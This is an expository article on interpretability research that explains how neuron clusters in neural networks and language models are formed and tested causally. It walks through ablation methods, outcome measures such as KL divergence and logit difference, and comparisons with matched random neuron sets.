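# Testing neuron clusters by ablation and amplification

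## What a neuron cluster is and why it needs a causal test

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A network consists of layers of many simple units called neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that input. In convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, researchers usually count a whole channel (one filter applied at every position in the image) as one neuron.

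Much of the recent work concerns language models. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The keys on the table", a good model gives "are" a high probability and "is" a low one. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Inside the model, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers (called MLP layers in most papers) process the information at each position. "Neuron" normally means a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, count 86,016 neurons in just six of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model.

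Single neurons are also hard to study. Many respond to several unrelated concepts, a problem that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes as prevalent, and removing one neuron often changes very little. Researchers therefore group neurons into clusters (called modules or communities in some papers) and propose that each cluster does a particular job, such as adding numbers or closing brackets. It is difficult to find out whether a cluster actually does the proposed job.

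### Four ways of forming clusters

The first approach, used by Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, groups neurons using only the network's weights. It treats the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, with a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them. An algorithm called spectral clustering then splits the graph into a chosen number of groups, twelve in the main experiments, while trying to keep the connections between groups weak. Filan and colleagues score the split by dividing the strength of the edges leaving each group by the total edge strength attached to its members, then adding these fractions together. A low total means that the groups connect mostly within themselves. The method uses no inputs, so the clusters reflect only the network's wiring, not what the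 neurons respond to.

Other researchers run the network on many inputs and group neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did this with three Qwen2.5 models. They built a table with one row per neuron and one column per text, then sorted rows and columns into modules at the same time. Their algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time to the module that most improves an objective. The objective rewards strong activation inside modules and penalises very uneven module sizes. They named the modules only after sorting, using summaries of the texts that activated each one most, and called one "Algorithmic Programming".

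A third approach groups neurons by their estimated influence on the output. The estimate, called an attribution score, usually comes from a gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. Shilov and colleagues take the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top next token, multiply it by the neuron's activation and ignore the sign. A very active neuron therefore scores zero if it has no influence on the prediction. For each of ten million prompts, they keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then link two neurons if both are kept on far more prompts than their separate frequencies would predict. A community-detection algorithm finds the densely linked groups in the resulting graph, and these groups are the clusters.

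Finally, a researcher can start with a task and look for neurons that distinguish it from something else. Neuroscientists use such a contrast, called a localizer, to find language areas in the brain. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It records activations on grammatical sentences and matching ungrammatical ones, runs a t-test for each unit, and keeps the top 1%. Its units are outputs of whole layers, so they are not quite neurons in the usual sense. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, it estimates how much the answer would shift if the neuron's activation were replaced with its value on the other prompt, and it keeps the top 0.1%.

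Only the contrast method needs a task label from the start. The methods based on weights, correlated activations and shared attribution find clusters without one, so the researcher must work out afterwards what each cluster does. A cluster chosen for its response to grammar already comes with a hypothesis about its function, but a name given after reading the prompts that activate a cluster most strongly may sound plausible without being correct. The distinction is not strict, because Shilov and colleagues added 500,000 prompts from sources aimed at behaviours already known to depend on few neurons.

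### Why a clustering is not enough evidence

Many clustering algorithms return clusters even when the data contain none, as *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) warns. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral show why with an example in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. They consider a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair is linked with a probability of 2%, so the graph has no groups by construction. If one divides the nodes at random into seven equal modules, each module will contain about 8 internal links. Yet there is typically some division in which each module contains about 36. There are so many possible divisions that a few look highly modular by chance, and an algorithm that searches for the best division will tend to return one of them.

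Not every algorithm fails in this way. *Community detection algorithms* (2009) compared several on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, and one method always correctly returned a single group containing every node. Infomap did too, except when the nodes had few links, while the number of groups Cfinder returned rose rapidly as the links increased. The usual safeguard is to compare the result with a random baseline. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) explains that a high modularity score (roughly, the surplus of links inside groups over what chance would give) is meaningful only if it is appreciably higher than the best score for comparable random graphs. Filan and colleagues make the same kind of comparison by also clustering a copy of the network with the weights shuffled within each layer.

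Beating a random baseline is useful evidence that the grouping is not an accident, but it does not validate every cluster in the grouping or show what any of them does.

A more serious problem is that neurons that are active together may not affect the output in similar ways. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and clustered the same hidden layers using eight similarity measures. Four were "upstream", based on how neurons respond to inputs, and four were "downstream", based on how neurons affect the output. Clusters usually agreed well within each group of measures but little between the two groups, so neurons that responded alike mostly did not influence the output alike. Lange and colleagues had predicted that all eight measures would agree. Dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during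 training, raised the modularity score more than any other training technique they tried, apparently because it turned neurons into near-copies of one another. These networks had only 64 neurons per hidden layer, and large language models may not show the same degree of mismatch. Still, the result shows that correlated activity is not a substitute for a test of influence.

A neuron can track something that it has no influence on, because its activation may carry information that no later layer uses. The same problem affects probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a concept off a model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. Yu and colleagues' evaluation is open to the same objection. With ten modules in their largest model, a linear classifier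 that received only the modules' average activations predicted the category of about 75% of unseen texts. This result shows that the modules carry information about the kind of text, but not whether the model would program any worse without its programming module.

Evidence is mixed on whether selective neurons matter more than others. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes image-recognition experiments in which neurons that responded selectively to one class were only slightly more important than others. The correlation between selectivity and the largest loss of accuracy on any class had a magnitude of about 0.22. Some selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. By contrast, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites a study of language in which removing the selective units caused more damage. One therefore cannot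 tell in advance whether selective neurons will matter more in a given case.

Attribution scores are a better basis for clusters because they estimate each neuron's effect on the output. They are still only estimates, since a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and removing a neuron is often a large one. Han and colleagues say that their attribution method approximates a neuron's causal role without directly testing it, so they also ran removal experiments.

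### The form of the test and its origin in lesion studies

The test comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long damaged tissue in a controlled way and observed which abilities suffered. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, cite work on cats in which destroying a particular set of neurons in the visual cortex revealed their role in developing the cortex's division between the two eyes. They argued that artificial networks had become large enough to warrant the same kind of study. Artificial networks are much easier to study this way, since the researcher can choose the exact neurons, test the same damage on thousands of inputs and reverse it afterwards.

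In a network the lesion is called ablation: the researcher replaces the activations of the chosen neurons with values that carry no information, or the wrong information, about the current input. Zero is the simplest choice. The opposite intervention, amplification, raises activations above their natural values. Either way, the quantity of interest has the same general form:

effect = M(intact model) − M(model with the cluster altered)

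Here M is any measure of behaviour. Meyes and colleagues used accuracy on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Their small network scored 94.6% when intact, and disabling one neuron, unit 12 in the first hidden layer, lowered accuracy to about 50%, an effect of 44.5 percentage points. For language models, M is often the log-probability of the correct next token. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) defines a neuron's effect as the average drop in that log-probability when the neuron's output is set to zero. On a single prompt, an effect of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that ablation halved the probability of the correct token. The paper also ranks neurons by how much their activation reveals about the type of prompt. That ranking involves no intervention, so the two rankings can disagree.

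With measures like these, where higher is better, a positive effect means the alteration made the behaviour worse. The effect can also be negative, and its sign can depend on M. Disabling unit 3 in the digit network lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) continues the lesion tradition by disabling attention heads in 11 language models until their answers resemble aphasia, the loss of language that follows brain damage. It reports such lesions for every model on two storytelling and description tasks. Restoring a single head usually removed the aphasia-like speech, but a classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambled output and only 13% as healthy speech. Although heads are not neurons, the finding illustrates why researchers test components in groups, because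 the particular impairment depended on nearly all of the disabled heads together.

### Four different claims about a cluster

Someone who says that a cluster "does" verb agreement could mean several things. Necessity means that the model depends on the cluster, so ablating it changes behaviour more than ablating a matched control would. A matched control is an equally large set of other neurons from the same layers, with similar activity where possible. Selectivity means that ablating the cluster harms agreement but spares other tasks. Sufficiency means that agreement survives when the researcher keeps the cluster and ablates the other neurons in a stated part of the network. Control means that changing the cluster's activity moves behaviour in a predicted direction.

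An invented example shows how these come apart. Suppose a language model takes two tests. In one it chooses between "is" and "are", with half the sentences requiring each, so that guessing scores 50%. In the other it completes sums that have a one-digit answer, where guessing scores 10%. The model contains these clusters:

- A word-order cluster in an early layer tracks which word stands where. Both tests depend on it, along with other neurons in that layer.
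- A number cluster in a later layer marks the subject as singular or plural, using different neurons for each. A second set of neurons in the same layer duplicates it.
- A long-gap cluster, also in the later layer, preserves the subject when many words separate it from the verb.
- A dormant cluster in the later layer has strong connections to the word "are" but is almost silent on ordinary text.

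| Cluster (all figures invented) | Agreement score after ablating it | Sums score after ablating it | Agreement score after ablating the rest of its layer | How often the model writes "are" after a singular subject when the cluster is amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model, for comparison | 96% | 96% | 96% | 4% |
| Word-order | 50% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Number | 96% | 96% | 90% | 5% |
| Long-gap | 90% | 96% | 52% | 5% |
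| Dormant | 96% | 96% | 50% | 88% |

The word-order cluster is necessary but has none of the other properties. The number cluster is nearly sufficient, but ablating it does no harm because the duplicate takes over, and amplifying it strengthens the "singular" and "plural" signals equally. The long-gap cluster is selective, since ablating it harms only agreement, but the model still scores 90% without it. The dormant cluster can be used to control the verb, but it plays no part in how the model normally chooses one. A researcher who ran only ablations would dismiss both the number cluster and the dormant cluster, and one who ran only amplifications would wrongly conclude that the model normally uses the dormant cluster to choose verbs.

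Real networks show similar splits. Unit 12 in the digit network of Meyes and colleagues was highly necessary but not very selective. Ablating it reduced accuracy by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and by around 30 on 6 and 8. Ablating unit 19 reduced overall accuracy by only 11.6 points, and most of the loss was on the digit 1. Necessity and selectivity can also be confused when testing whole sets of neurons. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that earlier attempts to locate a "language network" in language models did not check whether ablation harmed language selectively. It adds that ablation can damage a behaviour without covering all the units behind it, so a cluster that passes a necessity test may be only part of the mechanism.

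Removal and activation also need separate tests because an activation test can miss a real effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) ran both tests on features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-describe a model's activations as combinations of learned directions. In one check on a toy model, a feature that does influence the output showed an effect of exactly 0.0 when it was forced on in the wrong direction, because the model's output stage turns negative values into zero.

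## How a cluster is removed and how the change is measured

To apply the general formula for an effect, the researcher has to choose which values will replace the cluster's activations and which measure of behaviour to use. Both choices matter a great deal. In one comparison on the same neurons in the same model, accuracy fell eight times as much with one kind of replacement as with another.

### Ways of removing a cluster

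*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists three kinds of value that can replace an activation: zero, the activation's average and a chosen target value. It treats scaling, which multiplies the activation by a chosen factor, as a separate operation.

Zero ablation sets the activation of every neuron in the cluster to 0. It needs no data, but it erases both the information about the current input and each neuron's usual activation level, which later layers may rely on as a constant. Mean ablation replaces each neuron's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs, which preserves the usual level.

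Resample ablation replaces the cluster's values with those it had on another, randomly chosen input. All the values should come from the same input, because drawing each neuron's value separately would also break up the patterns within the cluster. Counterfactual ablation also copies values from another input, but the researcher chooses an input that differs from the original in one relevant respect. For example, on "The keys on the table", the cluster might receive the values it had on "The key on the table".

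Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a fifth method, which fixes the component at whichever constant does the least damage:

c* = the constant c that minimises the average of L(M(x, c), M(x)) over the test inputs x

Here M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x, c) is its output with the component fixed at c, and L measures the gap between them. c* has no closed formula, so Li and Janson usually start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They also prove that no other method whose replacement is independent of the input can produce a smaller average gap. If a method draws its replacement at random, its average gap is the average over the constants it might draw, which cannot be smaller than the average gap for the best constant, c*.

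A researcher can also mask weights (set them to zero) instead of changing activations. Masking all of a neuron's outgoing weights has the same effect as zero-ablating the neuron at every position in the text. Masking its incoming weights fixes its activation at a constant that depends on its bias, a learned number that the neuron adds to its inputs. Li and Janson note that some methods for pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting parts of them, add a learned constant after the deletion and so come close to optimal ablation.

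| Method | What replaces the activation | Information destroyed | Off-distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything about the current input, plus the usual level | Yes, if the neuron is rarely near 0 |
| Mean | Average over reference inputs | Everything about the current input | Often, since the neuron may never take its average value |
| Resample | Values from a random input | Everything about the current input | Natural values, but usually in an unnatural combination with other neurons |
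| Counterfactual | Values from a chosen partner input | Only what differs between the two inputs | Natural values, in a less unnatural combination |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | Everything about the current input | Possibly, since nothing keeps the constant within the natural range |
| Masking outgoing weights | 0, as far as later layers are concerned | Same as zero ablation | Same as zero ablation |

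Counterfactual ablation is the only method here that leaves some information about the current input in place, so it can miss a cluster that is necessary for the task. For example, a cluster that marks the second word as the subject would have the same activations on "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Swapping its activations between the two sentences would change nothing, even if the model could not choose a verb without it.

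The names are not standard. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives "resample ablation" as another name for activation patching, the general technique of overwriting activations with ones saved from a different run. Li and Janson use "resample ablation" only for random draws. A reader therefore has to check where the inserted values came from. Changing weights can also give a different kind of evidence from changing activations. *Weight Patching* (2026) copies weights from one model to another. It uses activation patching to find where information takes effect during a run, and weight replacement to find the parameters the information comes from.

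### A worked example

Suppose that a neuron takes the value 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and that it feeds the output with a weight of 1. Any change in the neuron then changes the output by the same amount. The mean squared change in the output is:

- 26 under zero ablation, because the output moves by 4 or by 6, and (16 + 36) / 2 = 26
- 1 under mean ablation, because the average is 5 and the output always moves by 1
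- 2 under resampling, because half of the draws match the original value and the other half are off by 2, and (0 + 4) / 2 = 2
- 4 if the researcher always inserts the opposite value, because the output always moves by 2

For any constant replacement c, the result equals the neuron's variance plus (mean − c)². Here the variance is 1 and the mean is 5, so 25 of the 26 points under zero ablation come from removing the usual level, and only 1 comes from losing the distinction between 4 and 6. A researcher would use 26 to measure how much the output depends on the neuron's whole contribution, and 1 to measure how much it depends on what the neuron distinguishes.

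Resampling doubles that figure because both the inserted value and the original vary. The 4 is the effect of a neuron that always carries the wrong signal, which is a larger disturbance than a missing signal.

Li and Janson show that the mean is also the optimal constant when the output is linear in the component and the researcher measures squared error, as in this example. Most networks are far from linear, and in them a wrong signal can raise the loss much more than a missing one. Li and Janson imagine a classifier that uses a single component to tell two inputs apart and always gives the right label a probability of 1. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability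 of 1 and the loss is infinite. Li and Janson call losing the information "deletion" and the harm from misleading information "spoofing".

### The off-distribution objection

In the worked example, the neuron never takes the value 0 or 5, so later layers were not trained on such values. Their output may therefore be poor for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. Han and colleagues avoided zeroing in their main experiments for this reason. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying models that score answers, also warns that patching, "especially zero ablation", can put activations off-distribution.

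Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found what they call tentative evidence that this happens. They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". They either replaced the second "John" with "Mary" or added random noise to the numbers that represent it. Certain attention heads copy the answer from earlier in the sentence, and on normal sentences they gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacing the name preserved this pattern with the two names' roles exchanged. Adding noise left the heads' attention split between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21, so it had disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda extend the worry to ablation, although this experiment tested noise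 in the input instead.

Li and Janson reply that nobody can keep a network's internal activations fully natural while changing some of them. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement creates a combination the network would never produce. Resampling in the worked example inserts only 4s and 6s, which are natural values. But if a second neuron always matches the first, later layers would never normally receive a 4 beside a 6, just as they would never receive a 0. A natural value can also do harm if it belongs to the wrong input, while an unnatural one is harmless if it has the same effect on later layers as the original.

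This is a good reply to the claim that a valid test requires natural activations, but it doesn't justify zero ablation, which can still cause damage unrelated to the information a cluster carries.

One remedy is to train the network with dropout, so that it learns to treat zero as a sign that a neuron is switched off. However, Li and Janson note that retraining changes the model under study and encourages it to spread the same computation over many neurons. Optimal ablation does not change the model, but the search for a harmless constant might activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Li and Janson doubt that a model would keep many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because these would waste capacity. But *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) describes redundancy as common in language models, even without dropout.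 It is therefore safer to conclude from a small effect under optimal ablation only that the model can manage without the cluster, not that it normally does.

### How much the choice of replacement matters

Han and colleagues compared three methods on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with 32 billion parameters. They ablated the neurons most important for one task and measured the loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain and in different domains. The figures below are average losses in percentage points.

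| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual: same domain | Counterfactual: other domains | Mean: same domain | Mean: other domains | Zero: same domain | Zero: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

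Ablation did more damage within the domain than outside it under every method, but the size of the damage varied. For physical reasoning, the loss within the domain was 14.9 points under counterfactual ablation and 1.8 under mean ablation. The most affected domain was formal reasoning under counterfactual and mean ablation, but language under zero ablation. Han and colleagues also compared the damage to social tasks from ablating social neurons with the damage from ablating other domains' neurons. The difference was statistically significant under mean and zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation (p = 0.066).

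Han and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do the most harm, because the inserted values are "actively misleading" and push the model towards the wrong answer. Mean and zero ablation mostly withhold the right information. The way Han and colleagues selected neurons may also contribute, because their attribution score estimates the effect of counterfactual ablation and so favours neurons for which it is more harmful.

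Counterfactual ablation can be less misleading than this, depending largely on the partner input. Han and colleagues chose partners with a different correct answer. Li and Janson also used prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", with partners whose first year ends in 01 instead. Every completion is then equally valid, and the inserted values favour none of them.

This may explain why counterfactual ablation looks much milder in Li and Janson's comparison, which used the sentences about John and Mary and partner inputs with the names replaced by random different ones. They ablated 156 components of GPT-2 small, one at a time, and measured how far the output moved from the intact model's. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 88.9% of the effect under counterfactual ablation, 33.0% of the effect under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling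 and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. On Li and Janson's account, misleading information therefore caused almost nine-tenths of the typical zero-ablation effect. The zero-ablation ranking of the components had a correlation of 0.59 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.91 for optimal ablation. These components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the figures for neuron clusters could differ.

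The choice of ablation method can even reverse a conclusion about a circuit. A circuit is a set of connections that supposedly suffices for a behaviour, and researchers test it by ablating all the other connections. Li and Janson compared a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for the John and Mary task with circuits found by automatic search. Under optimal ablation, the hand-made circuit looked close to the best possible, since the best circuit of equal size reduced the gap to the intact model by only 29%. Under the other methods, automatic search found circuits with fewer connections and a gap 84–85% smaller, so a researcher using those methods would have concluded that the hand-made circuit was poor.

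Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen neurons inside the attention heads of four models. When intact, Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of these neurons ablated, its accuracy fell to 49.7% under mean ablation, 48.0% under zero ablation, and between 17.9% and 27.0% under resampling. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so ordinary resampling might well do less damage. In a vision model, mean and zero ablation both gave 48.65% accuracy with half the neurons ablated. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that the two methods often give similar results because most of the neurons they examined have activations centred on zero.

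### Which outcome to measure

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model prefers the right answer. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, averaged over items, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. The logit difference compares the right answer with one particular wrong answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two of them equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. KL divergence compares the model's whole output before and after ablation:

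KL = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over every possible next token t, where p(t) is its probability in the intact model and q(t) its probability after ablation.

Suppose that a model must choose between "are" and "is", that "are" is correct, and that ablation lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.55.

| Measure | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.60 |
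| Perplexity | 1.05 | 1.82 |
| Logit difference | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.41 |

If the same thing happened on every test sentence, accuracy would stay at 100% while the probability of the right answer fell from nearly 1 to just above 0.5. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the cluster did nothing. Accuracy can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a right answer becomes a wrong one, but the loss rises by only 0.04.

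Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it cancels out changes that affect both answers equally. For instance, a head that raises the score of every name is not specifically part of the mechanism for choosing between John and Mary. But the measure also fails to detect some damage. If ablation lowers "are" from 0.76 to 0.38 and "is" from 0.04 to 0.02, and the lost probability goes to unrelated words, the logit difference stays at 2.94 while the loss rises by 0.69.

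They advise against using raw probability because it can miss components that work against the right answer. Their experiments reversed ablation by giving the model a disturbed sentence and restoring one head's activations from the normal run. In the disturbed sentences, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Restoring one head known to hurt performance lowered the probability by 0.022, which was less than the cut-off of about 0.027, although the logit difference detected the head. With ablation, the problem arises when the right answer already has a probability near 1, because removing a harmful cluster can then raise it only slightly.

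Li and Janson prefer KL divergence for language models. It uses the probabilities of all next tokens, whereas a loss based on real text uses only the probability of the token that followed. It also cannot fall below zero, so the ablated model can never appear better than the intact one. But KL divergence does not show whether a change was harmful. If a component added noise to the predictions without changing the average loss, ablating it would produce a clear KL effect and no effect on loss. KL divergence therefore suits claims about how much a model's behaviour depends on a cluster, and accuracy or loss suits claims about an ability.

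These differences can change which parts of a model look important. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL completes facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", using noise to disturb the subject. Restoring feed-forward activations at the subject's last token had 1.74 times the effect of restoring them at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times the effect when measured by logit difference, which makes the middle tokens look more important. Two measures also conflict in Pochinkov and colleagues' results. When they ablated 90% of the attention neurons in the language model RoBERTa, zero ablation left higher accuracy than resampling from random tokens (11.2% against 7.6%) but also a higher loss (13.0 against 11.3).

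### Token positions and test inputs

A language model computes a separate activation for each neuron at every token, so the researcher must also choose at which tokens to measure and intervene. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. A neuron that marks "keys" as plural when the model reads that word, and is inactive afterward, would score close to zero at the last token, even though attention heads could carry the information forward to the verb.

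The results also depend on which part of the sentence the researcher changes. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", their tests missed most of the three heads that copy the answer. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost all of their techniques found all three. They suggest that each choice traces different information through the model, and they advise trying several.

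The measured effect also depends on the mix of test inputs. If the neuron in the worked example takes the value 6 on 90% of inputs instead of half, the effect of mean ablation falls from 1 to 0.36, because the mean is now close to the neuron's value on most inputs. The effect of zero ablation rises from 26 to 34. A test set made up mostly of plural subjects could therefore make a number cluster look unimportant under mean ablation but very important under zero ablation.

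Mean ablation also depends on which inputs are averaged. Suppose the 4s and 6s occur only on addition problems and the neuron is inactive on all other text. Its mean over addition problems is 5, but its mean over a general collection of text is close to 0, so replacing its activation with that second mean is nearly the same as zero ablation. Li and Janson average over the task's own prompts, while Han and colleagues average over a corpus, so their versions of mean ablation may remove different things.

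Counterfactual ablation further limits the test set because every input must be paired with a suitable second input. Han and colleagues required both prompts in a pair to have the same number of tokens and kept only problems on which the model answered both versions correctly. Filtering for correct answers leaves plenty of room for an ablation to lower accuracy, but the measured effect then applies only to problems the model could already solve.

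## Necessity: comparing a cluster with matched random neurons

If zeroing a cluster of 60 neurons lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points, the drop alone doesn't show that the cluster matters, because zeroing any other 60 neurons in the same layer might have lowered it just as much. When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a randomly chosen half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, accuracy fell by at least 10 points. Showing that a cluster is necessary therefore requires comparing it with matched controls.

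The comparison also answers part of the off-distribution objection. If zeroing neurons disrupts later layers regardless of what the neurons do, zeroing the random sets will cause the same disruption, and only the cluster's extra damage counts as evidence. This works only if the ablation disturbs the cluster and the random sets to a similar degree, so matching the number of neurons often isn't enough.

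### Three criteria for an important cluster

An early version of the test appears in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the forerunner of the clusterability study by Filan and colleagues. The network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified small pictures of clothing. After clustering its neurons into ten modules, the researchers split each module by layer and called the pieces sub-modules. Whole modules were so large that removing one would do serious damage in any case, and early layers represent different things from late ones. They then disabled one sub-module at a time by setting its incoming weights to zero. A sub-module counted as important if it met three criteria:

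- Accuracy fell by more than one percentage point.
- The fall was larger than for each of 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer.
- The sub-module held at least 5% of the layer's neurons.

Nine of the 24 sub-modules met all three criteria. Another five did more damage than any of the 100 random sets, but each caused a loss of less than one percentage point. The table shows four of the 24, with losses in percentage points.

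| Sub-module | Share of its layer | Accuracy lost | Average loss for random sets | More damage than all 100 random sets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, no. 3 | 24.5% | 18.70 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Layer 4, no. 2 | 41.4% | 2.79 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Layer 4, no. 8 | 21.9% | 0.54 | 0.29 | No |
| Layer 3, no. 9 | 12.1% | 0.16 | −0.10 | Yes |

The last two rows show that a raw drop in accuracy can be misleading. Removing sub-module 8 in layer 4 reduced accuracy over three times as much as removing sub-module 9 in layer 3, but removing any of five of the 100 random sets from layer 4 reduced it at least as much as removing sub-module 8. In layer 3, removing random neurons slightly improved accuracy on average, so even sub-module 9's loss of 0.16 points was unusual.

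The 5% rule suits a layer of 256 neurons but would exclude important clusters in a large language model. Shilov and colleagues found a cluster in Llama-3.1-8B that favours words starting with a vowel after the article "an". The cluster has one neuron in each of six layers, or 0.007% of each layer. Ablating these six neurons changed the model's predictions after "an" by a median KL divergence of 4.99, whereas ablating six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged.

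The 2020 experiment also ablated pairs of important sub-modules, with random sets as controls for one member of the pair. Removing sub-module 5 in layer 1 caused a drop of 10.2 points and removing sub-module 2 in layer 2 caused a drop of 3.5, but removing both caused a drop of only about 10.5. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* conjectures that in such cases all the information reaching the later sub-module comes from the earlier one. Removing sub-module 0 in layer 1 caused a drop of 5.5 points, but removing it together with the same layer-2 sub-module caused a drop of 20.1, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. One therefore can't predict the effect of removing several clusters by adding up the effects of removing each one.

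### From a single cluster to a whole clustering

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether a clustering method finds important groups more often than chance would. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Represent the network as a graph, as Filan and colleagues did, but with edges based either on the weights or on the squared rank correlation of the neurons' activations.
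2. Apply spectral clustering, either to the whole network at once or to each layer together with its neighbours. Hod and colleagues used 16 clusters for small and medium networks and 32 for large ones.
3. Split each cluster by layer into subclusters, and discard any that contain a single neuron or a whole layer.
4. Mask the weights into and out of each subcluster and record the drop in accuracy on test images. Do the same for 19 random sets of equal size from the same layer.
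5. Rank the subcluster among the resulting 20 sets, from most to least damaging, and convert the rank into a centred percentile, (rank − 0.5) / 20.
6. Combine the percentiles of all n subclusters into one number, the Fisher statistic.

A subcluster that does more damage than all 19 random sets has a centred percentile of 0.025, and one that does less damage than all of them has 0.975. The Fisher statistic is:

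F = (−1/n) Σ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the centred percentile of subcluster i. If subclusters were no different from random sets, the 20 possible percentiles would be equally likely and F would average 0.98. Higher values mean that more subclusters than expected have low percentiles. Under the same assumption, 2nF approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value, the probability of an F at least this high by chance.

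Consider an invented network with four subclusters:

| Subcluster | Random sets that did more damage | Centred percentile | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 19 | 0.025 | 3.69 |
| B | 0 of 19 | 0.025 | 3.69 |
| C | 14 of 19 | 0.725 | 0.32 |
| D | 19 of 19 | 0.975 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to about 7.72, so F is 1.93, almost twice the value expected by chance. Yet only A and B stand out, and D is less important than every random set. F is still high because the logarithm gives high ranks more weight than low ones. Moving a subcluster from the middle of the ranking to the top adds 3.0 to the sum, but moving it to the bottom subtracts only 0.67. A high Fisher statistic is therefore evidence that some clusters are unusually important, even if the typical cluster is not. With four subclusters, the p-value is about 0.05. Eight subclusters with the same pattern would give the same F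 but a p-value of about 0.014.

To describe the typical cluster, Hod and colleagues use an effect measure, which is the average over subclusters of:

2x / (x + m)

Here x is the accuracy lost by ablating the subcluster (or zero if accuracy rose), and m is the average loss from ablating its random sets. The score is 0 if ablating the subcluster does no damage and 1 if it does as much damage as ablating the average random set, and it can approach 2. If m is 1 point and ablating A, B, C and D lowers accuracy by 3, 3, 0.6 and 0 points, their scores are 1.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 0. These scores average 0.94, so the effect measure is slightly below 1 although the Fisher statistic is high.

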